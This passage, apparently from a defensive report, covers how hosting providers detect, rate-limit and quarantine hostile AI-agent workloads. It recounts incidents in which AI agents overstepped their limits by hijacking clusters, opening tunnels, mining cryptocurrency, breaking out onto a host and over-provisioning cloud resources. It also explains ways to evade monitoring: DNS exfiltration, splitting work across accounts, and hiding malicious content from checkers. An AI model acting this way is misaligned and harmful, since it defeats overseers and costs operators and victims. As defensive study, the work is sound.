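Combining signals is more promising. Suppose the provider acts only when a second, unrelated signal is also present, such as the use of a key from a new network. If that signal appears in 80% of hostile workloads and 5% of innocent ones, about 15 true alerts and 5 false ones remain. The provider misses four more hostile workloads but can act much faster on the rest. This works only if the two signals are unrelated in innocent workloads, and they are often related in the workloads of lawful agents.

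### Lawful agents that look hostile

Some innocent workloads set off several alarms at once because their normal work resembles an attack. At the larger laboratory in the portscan study, the test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign sources, and 29 of the 33 were web crawlers or proxies. Jung and colleagues concede that the crawlers were scanning the site, so the test had identified their behaviour correctly but could not determine whether it was acceptable.

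Build systems create similar trouble because they download packages from many places, run unfamiliar code, and create and destroy machines by the hundred. Security testers are the hardest case, since they scan ports, guess passwords and exploit flaws with the permission of the system's owner. The provider can't see that permission in a flow record, and a real attack can be mistaken for a hacking test, as the June 27 port sweep at OpenAI may have been. As more tenants give such work to agents, false alerts will probably increase even if attacks don't.

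Exempting trusted tenants entirely is the simplest remedy, but narrow exemptions are safer because an attacker who hijacks an exempt agent inherits its exemption. A provider could ask security testers to register their targets and dates, then ignore only scans of those targets. Elastic similarly advises that providers can turn down alerts for noisy routine work, such as repeated package installation on build machines, but should keep watching for credential theft and unusual destinations even when an approved agent is responsible. Jung and colleagues suggest demanding more evidence before blocking crawlers and proxies, or lifting such blocks automatically after a time. With automatic lifting, a mistaken block interrupts the tenant briefly but doesn't require a support case.

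### Checking an agent against its task

The provider has an easier job if it knows what each agent is supposed to do. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built on this principle for research computing clusters, where many scientists' jobs share machines and storage.

Each agent starts with a profile listing the files, network destinations, tools, running time, memory and exchanges with other agents that its task allows. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive one from the task description. Software in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to other machines, sends data or starts programs. Every second, the machine sends a signed summary to a central checker, which compares it with the profile. The checker also compares agents with one another. If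 one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, they may be passing stolen data.

The response depends on how serious the violation is:

1. For a minor violation, AEGIS throttles the agent's use of processor and memory.
2. For a moderate one, it withdraws the agent's access to shared files.
3. For a severe one, it pauses the job.
4. For a critical one, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

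Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one large machine against four kinds of attack. In the first, they hid instructions in a shared data file. In the second, another user's job left instructions in a temporary folder that the agent could read. The third used a compromised tool, and the fourth used several agents that cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all twelve runs, three of each attack, after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes.

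The half-second figure mostly reflects the test setup. Each attack began midway through a one-second reporting window, and the alert came at the end of the window. With ten-second windows, detection took five seconds. The figure also excludes the time needed to pause or end the job. Detection is still much faster than a complaint, which takes hours or days.

The accuracy results are harder to generalise. In a separate simulation with the same four attacks, AEGIS caught all of them. Monitoring outgoing data, auditing files and strict sandboxing each caught two, and analysing each agent on its own caught none. However, the researchers designed both the attacks and the checks, and removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. One of those checks, which looks for known patterns of injected instructions, is off by default.

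AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 innocent actions in six workflows. That sample is too small to show whether false alarms would outnumber real detections when hostile agents are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 7% per action, a test of 42 innocent actions would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. A large provider would need a rate many times lower than 7%.

Most commercial hosts could not install this system as is, because it has to watch activity inside the operating system, which a VPS company usually can't do. An overly permissive profile would also allow the attack. Li and colleagues recommend the system for sites that control both how jobs start and how they are stopped. A VPS provider could use part of the idea by letting tenants declare which destinations an agent should contact, then alerting them when flow records show any others. This would miss data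 hidden in traffic to an approved model company, but it could catch a tunnel like the one ROME opened.

### Receiving and checking complaints

When telemetry misses an attack, the provider depends on outsiders to report it. M3AAWG recommends offering several ways to reach the abuse desk, including email, telephone and a web form, so that reports can still arrive if one fails. Each report should get an automatic reply with a ticket number and a copy of the original complaint. Organizations that send many reports may need an interface for submitting them in bulk. Public IP address records should list an abuse contact, including for customers who hold large blocks of addresses, because a victim often has only an IP address from a log.

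After 25 days of undetected attacks, Canali and colleagues sent the hosts daily emails about a phishing site and a malicious file on their test accounts. Half of the 22 companies never replied. Of the eleven that did, seven answered on the same day or the next, while one took 16 days on average. Another company's abuse address eventually sent an automatic reply telling the researchers to use a web form, which was hard to find and required them to open an account first.

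The provider then has to confirm that the complaint is true and concerns the right tenant. Cloud providers reassign IP addresses quickly, so a timestamp that is an hour off or lacks a time zone can lead the provider to blame the next tenant to use the address. If a complaint says that a server attacked a victim at 14:02, the provider can check its flow records to see whether the two machines exchanged traffic at that time.

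The victim's log may be misleading. Jung and colleagues point out that an attacker can forge the return address on connection attempts, making an innocent machine appear to be scanning. Completed connections are better evidence because the forger normally doesn't receive the reply needed to complete one.

A compromised website can also hide malicious content from the person checking it. *Increasing the Impact of Voluntary Action Against Cybercrime* (Çetin, 2020) describes websites infected by the Asprox botnet. In one campaign, the sites showed an error message instead of the malicious file to any IP address that had visited before. An abuse desk that opened the link twice could easily conclude that the tenant had removed the file. Çetin's team had to use fresh addresses and repeat its checks over several days before it counted a site as clean. An agent that controls a web server could use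 the same trick, so an error page is weak evidence that the problem is over.

### False reports

A provider that believes every complaint gives attackers an easy way to take other people's sites offline. Canali and colleagues tested this by sending complaints about harmless pages to nineteen companies. One message said that a page offended the sender's religious views, and another said that a page looked like a phishing scam. One company suspended the account and another deleted all its pages. A third forced a password reset and disabled the site's home page and its only picture. Two more threatened suspension but didn't follow through.

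Two of the companies that never answered the real complaints did act on the false ones, one with a threat and the other with the password reset, so caution about false reports does not explain why so many companies had ignored the real ones. Only four companies replied to the false complaints in a way the researchers found fully satisfactory, by inspecting the site and explaining that it was clean.

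Language models have probably made the problem worse, since anyone can now produce a detailed and plausible complaint in seconds. A provider can no longer treat good writing and technical vocabulary as signs of a serious reporter. It has to check the claims against its own records, and if it must act before then, it should choose a measure it can quickly undo.

M3AAWG suggests that providers handle reports from trusted sources, such as the operators of widely used blocklists, before similar complaints from others. More serious abuse should still come first, so a trusted reporter's spam complaint should wait behind a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a victim with traffic.

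### Do notices speed up cleanup?

In experiments, abuse reports helped get sites cleaned up, but many stayed infected. Vasek and Moore (2012) sent reports about websites that were distributing malware. According to Çetin's summary of their results, 62% of the sites they reported in detail were clean after 16 days, compared with 45% of those they didn't report. Short reports without details worked no better than sending no report.

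Çetin and four colleagues described a similar experiment on Asprox sites in a 2016 journal article. They randomly assigned infected addresses to a control group or to one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology, and StopBadware, an established anti-malware organisation. The messages differed only in the sender and the address of an advice page. Each went to both the hosting provider and the site's owner. The botnet changed its behaviour partway through, so the researchers analysed two campaigns separately.

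| Sender | Clean after 16 days, first campaign | Clean after 16 days, second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% | 26% |
| Individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Notices made a statistically significant difference in both campaigns, but the differences among the three senders were not significant. StopBadware had the best result in the first campaign, when each group had only about 20 sites. A familiar name seems to add little by itself. Trusted-reporter schemes may still help if hosts can judge reporters by their record of accurate complaints. The hosts in this experiment had no such record, because none of the three senders regularly sent abuse reports.

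Hosting providers were much easier to reach than site owners. Of 240 notices to owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the address did not exist, while only one notice to a host bounced. Cleanup rates varied widely among hosts. One company cleaned up all of its infected sites, while another with many more cleaned up about a fifth. About 9% of hosts opened the page of cleanup advice. After three days, 54% of their sites were clean, compared with 29% for the others, but the difference over the full 16 days was not significant.

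Even when notices worked, cleanup was slow compared with an agent attack. In the second campaign, the median time to clean a site was between one and a half and three days, counting only the sites that were cleaned. The July agents took control of several Hugging Face clusters in about half a day. A detailed notice helps fix the cause, but the provider needs another way to limit the harm while it waits, such as quarantine.

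### Which complaints come first

An abuse desk cannot investigate every complaint at once. M3AAWG's 2015 guidance ranks complaints from P0, the most urgent, to P4. P0 includes child exploitation, P1 includes command channels, denial of service and some kinds of data theft, P2 includes phishing and password guessing, and P3 includes spam. The table compares some of these categories with the 2025 and 2026 agent cases.

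| Activity | Priority in 2015 | Role in the agent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Command channel | High (P1) | Agents used a public dataset to control Hugging Face's machines |
| SSH forwarding | Low (P3) | The closest category to the tunnel that ROME opened |
| Port scanning | Very low (P4) | ROME probed internal network resources |
| Exploitable service | Very low (P4) | An application without a login gave agents their base at Modal |
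| Cryptocurrency mining | Not listed | ROME used training hardware for it |

The ranking mostly reflects how much harm each activity does by itself. A port scan does almost none, while a command channel means that someone already controls other people's machines. This order is reasonable if attackers move slowly, because the abuse desk can deal with a scan later if it leads to anything. But a fast agent may set up its command channel while a complaint about its scanning is still waiting behind the day's spam complaints. The channel may then look like ordinary use of a public service, in which case nobody will file a P1 complaint about it.

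Giving every scan top priority would not work either, because an abuse desk would have no time left for command channels. On a single day in the 2004 study, the test found nearly 14,000 hostile sources at one laboratory, where the existing detector had flagged 122. The laboratory could not handle thousands of blocks a day.

Providers would do better to judge a scan by the account's other activity. M3AAWG already allows for this: it says that each case needs its own assessment and that a massive spam campaign may be more urgent than the command server of a dormant botnet. A provider could leave a single scanning complaint at P4 for human review and automatically slow the workload down. It could raise the priority if the same account has just used a key from a new network, opened a tunnel or started creating many servers.

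Complaints from several victims should also carry more weight than a complaint from one. M3AAWG recommends searchable tickets so that staff can group duplicate reports and avoid repeating work. The same search could show that five organisations have complained about one workload within an hour. Staff should check that the complaints are independent, because one malicious person could easily send all five.

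## Throttling traffic, computing and spending

While a complaint waits for review, the provider can slow the workload. If the complaint is wrong, the tenant has lost some time but no data. Throttling doesn't remove a hostile agent, though, and some attacks can do their damage within limits that an ordinary customer would never notice.

### The token bucket

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens, and the provider's software adds r tokens per second until it is full. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait or fails. A workload that starts with a full bucket can therefore perform at most

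$$b + rt$$

actions in t seconds. The number b sets how large a sudden burst can be, and r sets the long-run rate.

Suppose the provider limits first contacts with new addresses to a burst of b = 60, replenished at r = 1 per second. A scanner that attempts 500 new addresses per second would normally reach 300,000 in ten minutes. Under the limit, it would reach 60 + 600 = 660. Scanning a network of 65,536 addresses would take about 18 hours instead of about two minutes.

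A web shop that contacts 40 new servers when it starts, and one a minute after that, never runs out of tokens. But a lawful web crawler that visits 20 new sites per second would lose about 95% of its capacity.

What the provider counts matters as much as the limit it sets. Counting only new destinations, rather than every connection, avoids slowing a shop that contacts the same payment company thousands of times a day.

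### The virus throttle

This idea goes back to the fast-spreading worms of the early 2000s, one of which infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory proposed an automatic response. He explained that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, whereas a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it contacted recently.

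The throttle keeps a short list of recent destinations. Connections to those go straight through, while connections to any other machine join a queue that the throttle releases at a fixed rate. The queue soon empties on a healthy machine but keeps growing on one infected by a worm, so its length also serves as an alarm. If the throttle releases one connection per second and stops any program with 100 waiting, it stops a scanner that attempts 500 per second after about a fifth of a second.

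In a later test, a working version of the filter stopped a real worm, Nimda, in under a second and also stopped several versions of a test worm. Williamson applied the filter to records of web browsing and reported that it did not affect normal traffic, but that result may not carry over to rented servers. A limit on new outgoing connections should rarely affect a typical web server, which mostly answers incoming ones. It could disrupt crawlers, mail servers and monitoring tools, which contact new machines all day.

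The throttle might have slowed the July agents' search for targets, but it would have done little once they controlled a machine. The hijacked machines at Hugging Face kept fetching commands from the same dataset, so the throttle would have let those connections through.

### Processor time, management calls and new machines

A hypervisor can limit each virtual machine to a share of the physical processor. This is most useful against cryptocurrency mining, because a miner limited to a fifth of a processor earns about a fifth as much. The same limit would make a legitimate film-rendering job take five times as long. AEGIS, the monitoring system for research clusters, uses this kind of limit for minor violations.

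Processor limits do much less against an agent that steals credentials, because the rented machine usually only has to run short commands. They work better if the agent's model also runs on the provider's hardware, because the limit then slows every decision the agent makes.

Limits on management calls can be tighter, since most tenants rarely create servers, issue keys or read stored secrets. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in five and a half hours on July 19. A token bucket with a capacity of 10 and a refill of 10 per hour would have limited a single identity to 65 reads in that time. Agents with several identities could have read more. A legitimate application that loads 200 secrets at startup would need a higher limit.

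The provider should limit the total size of new machines as well as their number, because one large server can do the work of dozens of small ones.

### The $6,531 cloud bill

An incident involving DN42 in May 2026 shows what can happen without such a limit. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network, gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On May 9, an account that introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" asked to join so it could index the network. It said its user had set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

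The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it decided the job needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

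The evidence for the bill is weak. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders cannot check. The $6,531.30 figure also comes from an email in which the operator asked for donations. But the mechanism is plausible, and there are similar cases.

A size limit would have prevented most of the cost. With a limit of 32 virtual processors across the account, AWS would have refused even the first of the five machines, and the agent could still have done the scan on a small one. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends a similar rule that blocks expensive machine types in any account an agent uses.

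### Spending caps

A spending cap covers everything that costs money, including the use of AI models. It needs an up-to-date meter to work. If an agent spends s dollars per hour and the cap acts after a delay of d hours, a cap of C dollars allows total spending of about

$$C + sd$$

The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 per hour. A $100 cap enforced within five minutes would have limited the bill to about $123. But InfoQ reports that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. With a delay that long, the same cap might not have saved the operator any money.

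Model usage can be even more expensive. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models. The agency's chatbot needed only a small, cheap model, but its keys gave access to all the models. Restricting the keys to the one it needed would have made the theft much less profitable.

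Losses on this scale can happen without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, in which a financial company's accounting agent kept trying to fix a corrupted record. The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

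A limit of one call per second would still have let that agent spend about $12,000 in an hour, because each call cost about $3. Measuring the bucket in dollars works better, since an expensive call then uses more of the allowance than a cheap one. AWS's activity log records a new machine or a model call within minutes, so a provider can estimate the cost from its price list without waiting for the bill.

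AWS announced spending caps for Bedrock on December 1, 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent*. Such caps will contain a runaway agent only if they block further calls based on recent usage. If they only send a warning email, the agent can keep spending until someone reads it and responds.

A cap that blocks activity can also go wrong. On July 16, 2026, a configuration error at AWS inflated customers' estimated charges. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) describes estimates of up to $2.5 trillion and one user who reported panicking and destroying everything in the account. In a statement quoted by The Stack, AWS said the error had also set off customers' budget alerts. *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that AWS's alarms detected the problem within eight minutes but neither stopped the calculation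 nor alerted its engineers. The wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours.

If every customer had had a hard cap tied to those estimates, the error could have shut down many innocent businesses at once. It would be safer for the provider to check a sudden jump in cost against actual usage before acting. The provider could also have the cap block new machines and model calls but leave existing servers and stored data in place. A shop with an unexpectedly busy day would then stay online but couldn't add capacity until someone raised the cap.

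Spending caps mostly protect the person who pays. They do little for outside victims if the attack is cheap. For example, a scan that runs on a $5 server would never reach a $100 cap.

### Who shares the limit

The harm to innocent people depends heavily on what the provider attaches the limit to.

| Limit applies to | Who slows down | How an agent can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| One workload | That workload and the people who use it | Start more workloads |
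| One account | All of the tenant's workloads, or all of a reseller's customers | Open or steal more accounts |
| One address | Everyone behind the address | Move to another address |

The best measurements of the harm from per-address limits come from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) examines carrier-grade NAT, which lets an internet provider put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one IPv4 address. The subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

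To find the shared addresses, the researchers trained a classifier on more than 200,000 known examples, along with VPN, proxy and single-subscriber addresses. It relied largely on how varied the traffic was, since thousands of people use more kinds of software and visit more unrelated sites than one household does. The classifier was 98% accurate on labelled addresses not used in training. Accuracy on the whole internet could be lower, because the labels came from sources such as network names and route measurements, which don't cover every carrier.

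Website owners using Cloudflare rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often as others, although the shared addresses did not send more automated traffic. Cloudflare judged that bots made 4.8% of requests from the median shared address, compared with 4.7% for other addresses. The mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some of the others sent only bot traffic.

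This is probably mostly because people who share an address also share its request limit. Suppose a website allows each address 100 requests per minute. If 500 people share an address and each makes one request every two minutes, they send 250 requests per minute. The site then limits all 500, although none has done anything unusual. Because each shared address has so many people behind it, the difference in how many people these limits affect is probably much larger than threefold.

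The burden also falls unevenly. North American and European organisations received most of the early IPv4 addresses, so carriers in Africa and much of Asia rely more on sharing them. Giotsas and Fayed found that African carriers also appear to put more users behind each shared address. Outright blocks on shared addresses cut people off, and some have led to court disputes.

Attackers can change addresses. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and rotated its addresses without a human operator. A strict limit per address would have briefly slowed each address, along with anyone else using it.

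Cloudflare studied visitors to websites, but a hosting provider's tenants can also share an outgoing address, for example on a sandbox platform. An outside victim sees only the shared address. The provider knows which workload opened each connection, so it can apply the limit to that workload alone, before its traffic mixes with that of other tenants.

### Attacks that stay under the limit

Throttling limits how many actions an agent can take, but an agent may need only one management call to delete a database, and no reasonable rate limit would prevent that call. For deletions, a provider can require the owner's confirmation or keep the deleted data recoverable for several days.

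Data theft can also succeed at low speeds. A workload limited to 1 megabit per second, which is too slow for many businesses, can still send out almost 11 gigabytes a day. At that speed, sending the 731 MB file that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face would have required about an hour and a half. Hundreds of passwords and keys would fit into a second or two of traffic.

An agent can also divide its work among sandboxes or accounts. If each new sandbox starts with a full bucket of 60 tokens, an agent that replaces its sandbox every second can reach about 36,600 addresses in ten minutes instead of 660. The provider can prevent this by making all of an account's workloads draw on one bucket. However, an agent with k separate accounts still gets k(b + rt) actions, so about 455 accounts would restore the scanner's original speed in the earlier example.

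M3AAWG lists malicious signups across many accounts and platforms as a separate type of abuse. It advises providers to approve new accounts before activating them and to keep records of accounts closed for fraud. A provider could also make accounts that share a payment card draw on the same bucket. This would be unfair to some customers, such as a web agency that uses one card to pay for dozens of unrelated clients, so the provider would need a way to separate their accounts on request.

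### Default limits for new accounts

A default limit works before anyone detects a compromise, which is its main advantage over the other measures. M3AAWG recommends that providers limit new accounts and raise the limits only when the customer shows a credible need. It suggests restricting programmatic access, server creation, new domains and increases in bandwidth. It would reserve the widest access for customers of more than 12 months who respond to the provider's requests and work to prevent abuse.

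Most new customers start small, so such limits don't affect them. The limits hold back customers who need a lot of capacity immediately, such as a company launching a product or a research group with a deadline. Twelve months is much too long for them to wait. A strict limit may also push them towards a provider with weaker controls, which gives providers a commercial reason to set limits too high.

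Account age is also a poor guide when an attacker has taken over a long-standing account. The billing history of the agency that lost $14,000 would have been more useful than the account's age. A limit of $150, about ten times the agency's usual monthly bill, would have stopped the attackers after about 15 minutes at their average rate of spending, provided the usage meter was up to date.

Limits based on past use would still throttle legitimate bursts, but the provider can let tenants book extra capacity for particular dates or pay a deposit to raise the limit immediately. The provider should confirm large increases with a person by telephone, because an agent that can create servers may also be able to submit the request form for more.

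## Isolating the workload

Quarantine can stop attacks that stay under a rate limit, such as the theft of a few passwords. But it does more damage than throttling if the alert is false, because the workload may stop serving anyone.

Suppose again that a software company runs an agent, a customer database and a booking site for clinics from one account, this time with each on its own virtual machine. The provider sees the agent's machine breaking into a stranger's server. It could respond in this order:

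1. Find the smallest unit that contains the agent.
2. Stop any system that would replace that unit automatically.
3. Pause the unit and copy its memory and disk.
4. Block its traffic from outside the machine.
5. Leave one route open for repairs.
6. Tell the tenant what happened and how to end the quarantine.
7. Release the unit once the tenant has met the conditions.

Pausing a machine or blocking its traffic takes seconds, while copying its memory can take minutes. If the agent is doing serious harm, the provider should take one of the quick steps immediately and accept some risk to the evidence.

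### Finding the unit and stopping its replacement

A provider that runs containers for its tenants can isolate a single container. A VPS provider usually has to isolate the whole virtual machine, even if the customer also runs something else on it, such as a booking site. If the agent has broken out onto the host, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19, the provider has to treat the host as compromised, and the response will affect the other customers on it too.

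Many tenants use software that keeps a fixed number of machines running in a group. When a quarantined machine fails its health checks, this software may delete it, along with the evidence, and start a new one from the same template. The new machine may have the same flaw, keys and agent. The provider should therefore remove the quarantined machine from its group and stop the group from adding machines. This freeze should cover only that group, because the tenant can't add capacity while it lasts.

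An agent may also restart elsewhere from saved state, as Anthropic's design allows. A provider that rents out only the container can't end the agent's session itself. It has to ask the tenant or whoever runs the harness to end it, and watch the account in the meantime for new workloads that contact the same destinations. A new copy can keep using the same credentials until someone disables them.

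### Preserving memory and disk

Powering off a virtual machine erases its memory, which may hold running commands, decrypted keys and part of the agent's session. If the provider pauses the machine instead, the hypervisor stops giving it processor time but leaves its memory in place, and the provider can then save both memory and disk. Writing 64 GB of memory to storage at 1 GB per second takes just over a minute. A provider that has designed its systems so that it cannot read tenants' memory may have to leave saving it to the tenant.

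The agent's notes and logs are unusually useful evidence. Flow records show which server the agent contacted, while its notes may show what it was trying to do and where it put stolen keys. The notes and logs can be wrong, because an agent can misdescribe its own actions and an intruder can edit the files. If they are on another company's systems, the provider should quickly ask that company to keep them. Some sandboxes, such as AWS's isolated sessions, destroy each session's virtual machine when the session ends, so the provider has to copy any evidence before then.

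The copies may contain working passwords, data stolen from other companies, and text that could redirect another agent. An investigator who analyses them with a language model should give it no credentials and no network access. The provider should also record a checksum for each copy, a short code calculated from its contents, so that it can later show that nobody has altered the copy. Restoring the tenant's service from such a copy could also restore the hostile agent.

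*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, 2012; RFC 6561) compares an infected computer to a crime scene. If the owner wants to report the infection to the police, nobody should clean the computer until investigators have collected the evidence. For a home computer, this could mean leaving the malware in place for weeks. A cloud provider can avoid most of the delay by keeping a copy of the disk while the tenant rebuilds the machine, although investigators may still want the original.

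### Cutting traffic but leaving a way in

The provider should filter traffic outside the machine, as Vercel does, and close any existing connections. Many firewalls check a connection against their rules only when it opens, so a tunnel like ROME's could otherwise survive a rule change. The block should cover the tenant's other machines as well as the internet, or the agent may move to the customer database. It should also cover the management interface and the local service from which many cloud machines fetch temporary keys.

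An agent can hide stolen data in the domain names it looks up, and a server run by the attacker can read them. This is easy to overlook, but the provider can prevent it by answering lookups only for approved names.

Incoming traffic is harder to restrict. If the agent shares a machine with the booking site, blocking incoming connections takes the site offline. Allowing them lets an attacker send commands disguised as web requests and collect data in the replies. The provider could accept connections only from a few known addresses, but a public website has to accept connections from anyone.

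Someone still needs access to the machine to repair it. The safest route is usually a console that the provider offers through the hypervisor, because it doesn't depend on the machine's network connection. The tenant's staff should log in with a temporary password, since an agent with administrator rights could record whatever they type.

Cutting outbound traffic also stops an agent from deciding on its next step if its model runs at another company. Scripts the agent has already started will continue, however, and an agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep working against whatever it can still reach.

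### Pausing, isolating, rescuing and destroying

In rescue mode, the provider restarts the machine from a small, clean operating system and attaches the original disk as data. The tenant can then inspect the disk without running any of the software on it.

| Measure | What it stops | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Everything the workload does | Memory and disk | Everything the workload serves, and soon its open connections |
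| Network isolation | Harm to other machines | Memory and disk, unless the agent alters them | Anything that needs the blocked connections |
| Rescue mode | Every program on the original disk | Disk, but not memory | The service, until the tenant repairs it |
| Destruction | This copy of the agent | Nothing, unless someone copied it first | The service, and any data without a backup |

Pausing is the best first response when the provider is confident that it has the right machine. Network isolation suits a machine that has to keep doing local work, but it leaves the agent free to delete or encrypt the tenant's files. Rescue mode is mainly for repairs after the provider has saved the machine's memory. Destroying the machine offers little that pausing doesn't, and the provider can't undo it if the alert was false.

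These measures can affect more than one machine. If the booking site checks its users' passwords on the agent's machine, isolating that machine closes the site. Network flow records from the previous few days can show which other machines regularly connect to it, though they may miss a monthly payroll job. The provider could allow one of those connections to continue or, if the harm isn't urgent, give the tenant time to start a clean replacement.

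Each exception also gives the agent a possible way out. OpenAI's test agents, for example, got out through the package store. An exception should allow traffic only from one source to one destination on one port, and expire unless someone renews it. If the quarantined machine needs software updates, it should get them from a package store that can't fetch arbitrary pages for it.

### Quarantine trials among home internet customers

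The best measurements of quarantine come from home broadband, where internet providers call it a walled garden. A customer with an infected device can reach only approved sites, and trying to visit any other site brings up a page that explains the problem. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied such a system at a European provider with several million customers. The system allowed access to 41 sites, including antivirus companies, webmail, online banks and a forum for elderly people.

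In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues followed 220 customers infected with Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers. They observed the provider's standard quarantine for 97 of them and randomly assigned the other 123 to quarantine with a clearer notice, to an email, or to no notice for 14 days. For comparison, they tracked infections among the provider's business customers and its budget brand's customers, none of whom received notices.

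| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard notice (observed) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice (observed) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice (observed) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

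The researchers counted a customer as clean only if three monitoring sources showed no sign of infection for another 21 days. By that standard, quarantined customers recovered more often and faster than those who got no notice, and the difference was statistically significant. But most of the quarantined customers would probably have recovered within 14 days anyway, so quarantine raised the share who did by about 18 percentage points. The email had no observable effect, although a trial with 40 people per group could have missed an improvement of up to about 20 points.

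Many customers recovered without help, partly because Mirai is normally stored only in a device's memory. A restart therefore removes it, but doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. In the laboratory, Mirai reinfected six of seven restarted devices within an hour. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the observed group showed another infection over the next five months, and Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few did. Business customers recovered the most slowly, perhaps because they leave more devices running constantly.

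*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial with 177 customers in 2019. A mail-server fault left only 16 in the email group. Among the 95 customers who answered a survey, 90% of those in quarantine were clean after two weeks, compared with 73% of those who received an email and 51% of those who received no notice. The email figure is based on 11 people, so it can't settle whether email works. Only 24% of the notified customers said they had followed all five cleanup steps, but 92% had followed at least one.

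A larger study, *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), tested whether quarantined customers would abuse the option to release themselves. It examined 1,736 quarantine actions on 1,208 customers, covering 38 types of malware. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form, but only twice in 30 days. In their first quarantine, 67% did so, and 71% of these had removed the infection, compared with 75% of customers released by staff. After a second quarantine, these cleanup rates fell to 48% for self-release and 63% for staff release, so staff involvement may matter more for repeat cases.

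This study had no control group, so it can't show how many customers would have recovered without quarantine. It does show how quarantine harmed innocent people. About 10% of customers complained about the disruption and 3% threatened to leave. Some ran shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic on home connections. Card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had closed until the provider restored their service. The provider's staff sometimes chose not to quarantine ransomware victims, who already knew about the infection and might need the internet to recover their files.

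Quarantine also helped with devices that were merely vulnerable. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,688 customers whose devices offered open services that attackers could use to amplify denial-of-service attacks. The provider sent notices on only one day a week and had few free places in quarantine, so the choice of customers was close to random. Of those it only quarantined, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those it only emailed and 53% of those who received no notice.

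The 53% is probably too high, because almost 30% of the customers who got no notice appeared in only one daily scan, and some of their devices may have just gone offline. Both kinds of notice may therefore help more than it appears. Email worked much better here than in the Mirai trial and drew far fewer complaints than quarantine, so a provider may reasonably start with a message when nobody is under attack.

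### Why cloud tenants may respond differently

These trials measured how soon customers repaired their devices. None measured how much harm quarantine prevents before the repair, which a provider facing a hostile agent needs to know first. All the trials took place at medium-sized European providers, possibly at the same one.

Speed is another problem. The home provider relied on daily reports of infected addresses and didn't quarantine anyone at weekends. OpenAI's agents took over several Hugging Face clusters over a weekend. Even the 26-hour median in the Mirai trial would be far too slow if the agent could keep acting until the customer fixed the device.

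A home customer soon notices a walled garden because web pages stop loading. Nobody browses the web on most rented servers, so a warning page there may go unseen. Livingood warned about the same problem with game consoles and internet telephones. A cloud tenant may first learn of the trouble when its own customers complain.

Restarting the machine is also less likely to help. An agent can resume from notes, scheduled jobs or a session log, much as QSnatch, malware that infects network storage devices, survives a restart. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared infection times for 760 customers, 228 of whom had QSnatch. About 30% of QSnatch infections lasted more than 180 days, and the average one lasted five times as long as the average Mirai infection. Most of the QSnatch victims interviewed described themselves as technically skilled, so cloud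 administrators may also be slow to fix a compromise. The provider had notified these customers only by email, so the study doesn't show whether quarantine would have helped.

A home internet provider usually can't tell which device is infected, so it cuts off the whole household. A cloud provider can often isolate the agent's machine and leave the customer's other services, such as a database or booking site, running. Customers may then have less reason to complain, but they may also feel less urgency to fix the problem.

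### Telling the tenant and ending the quarantine

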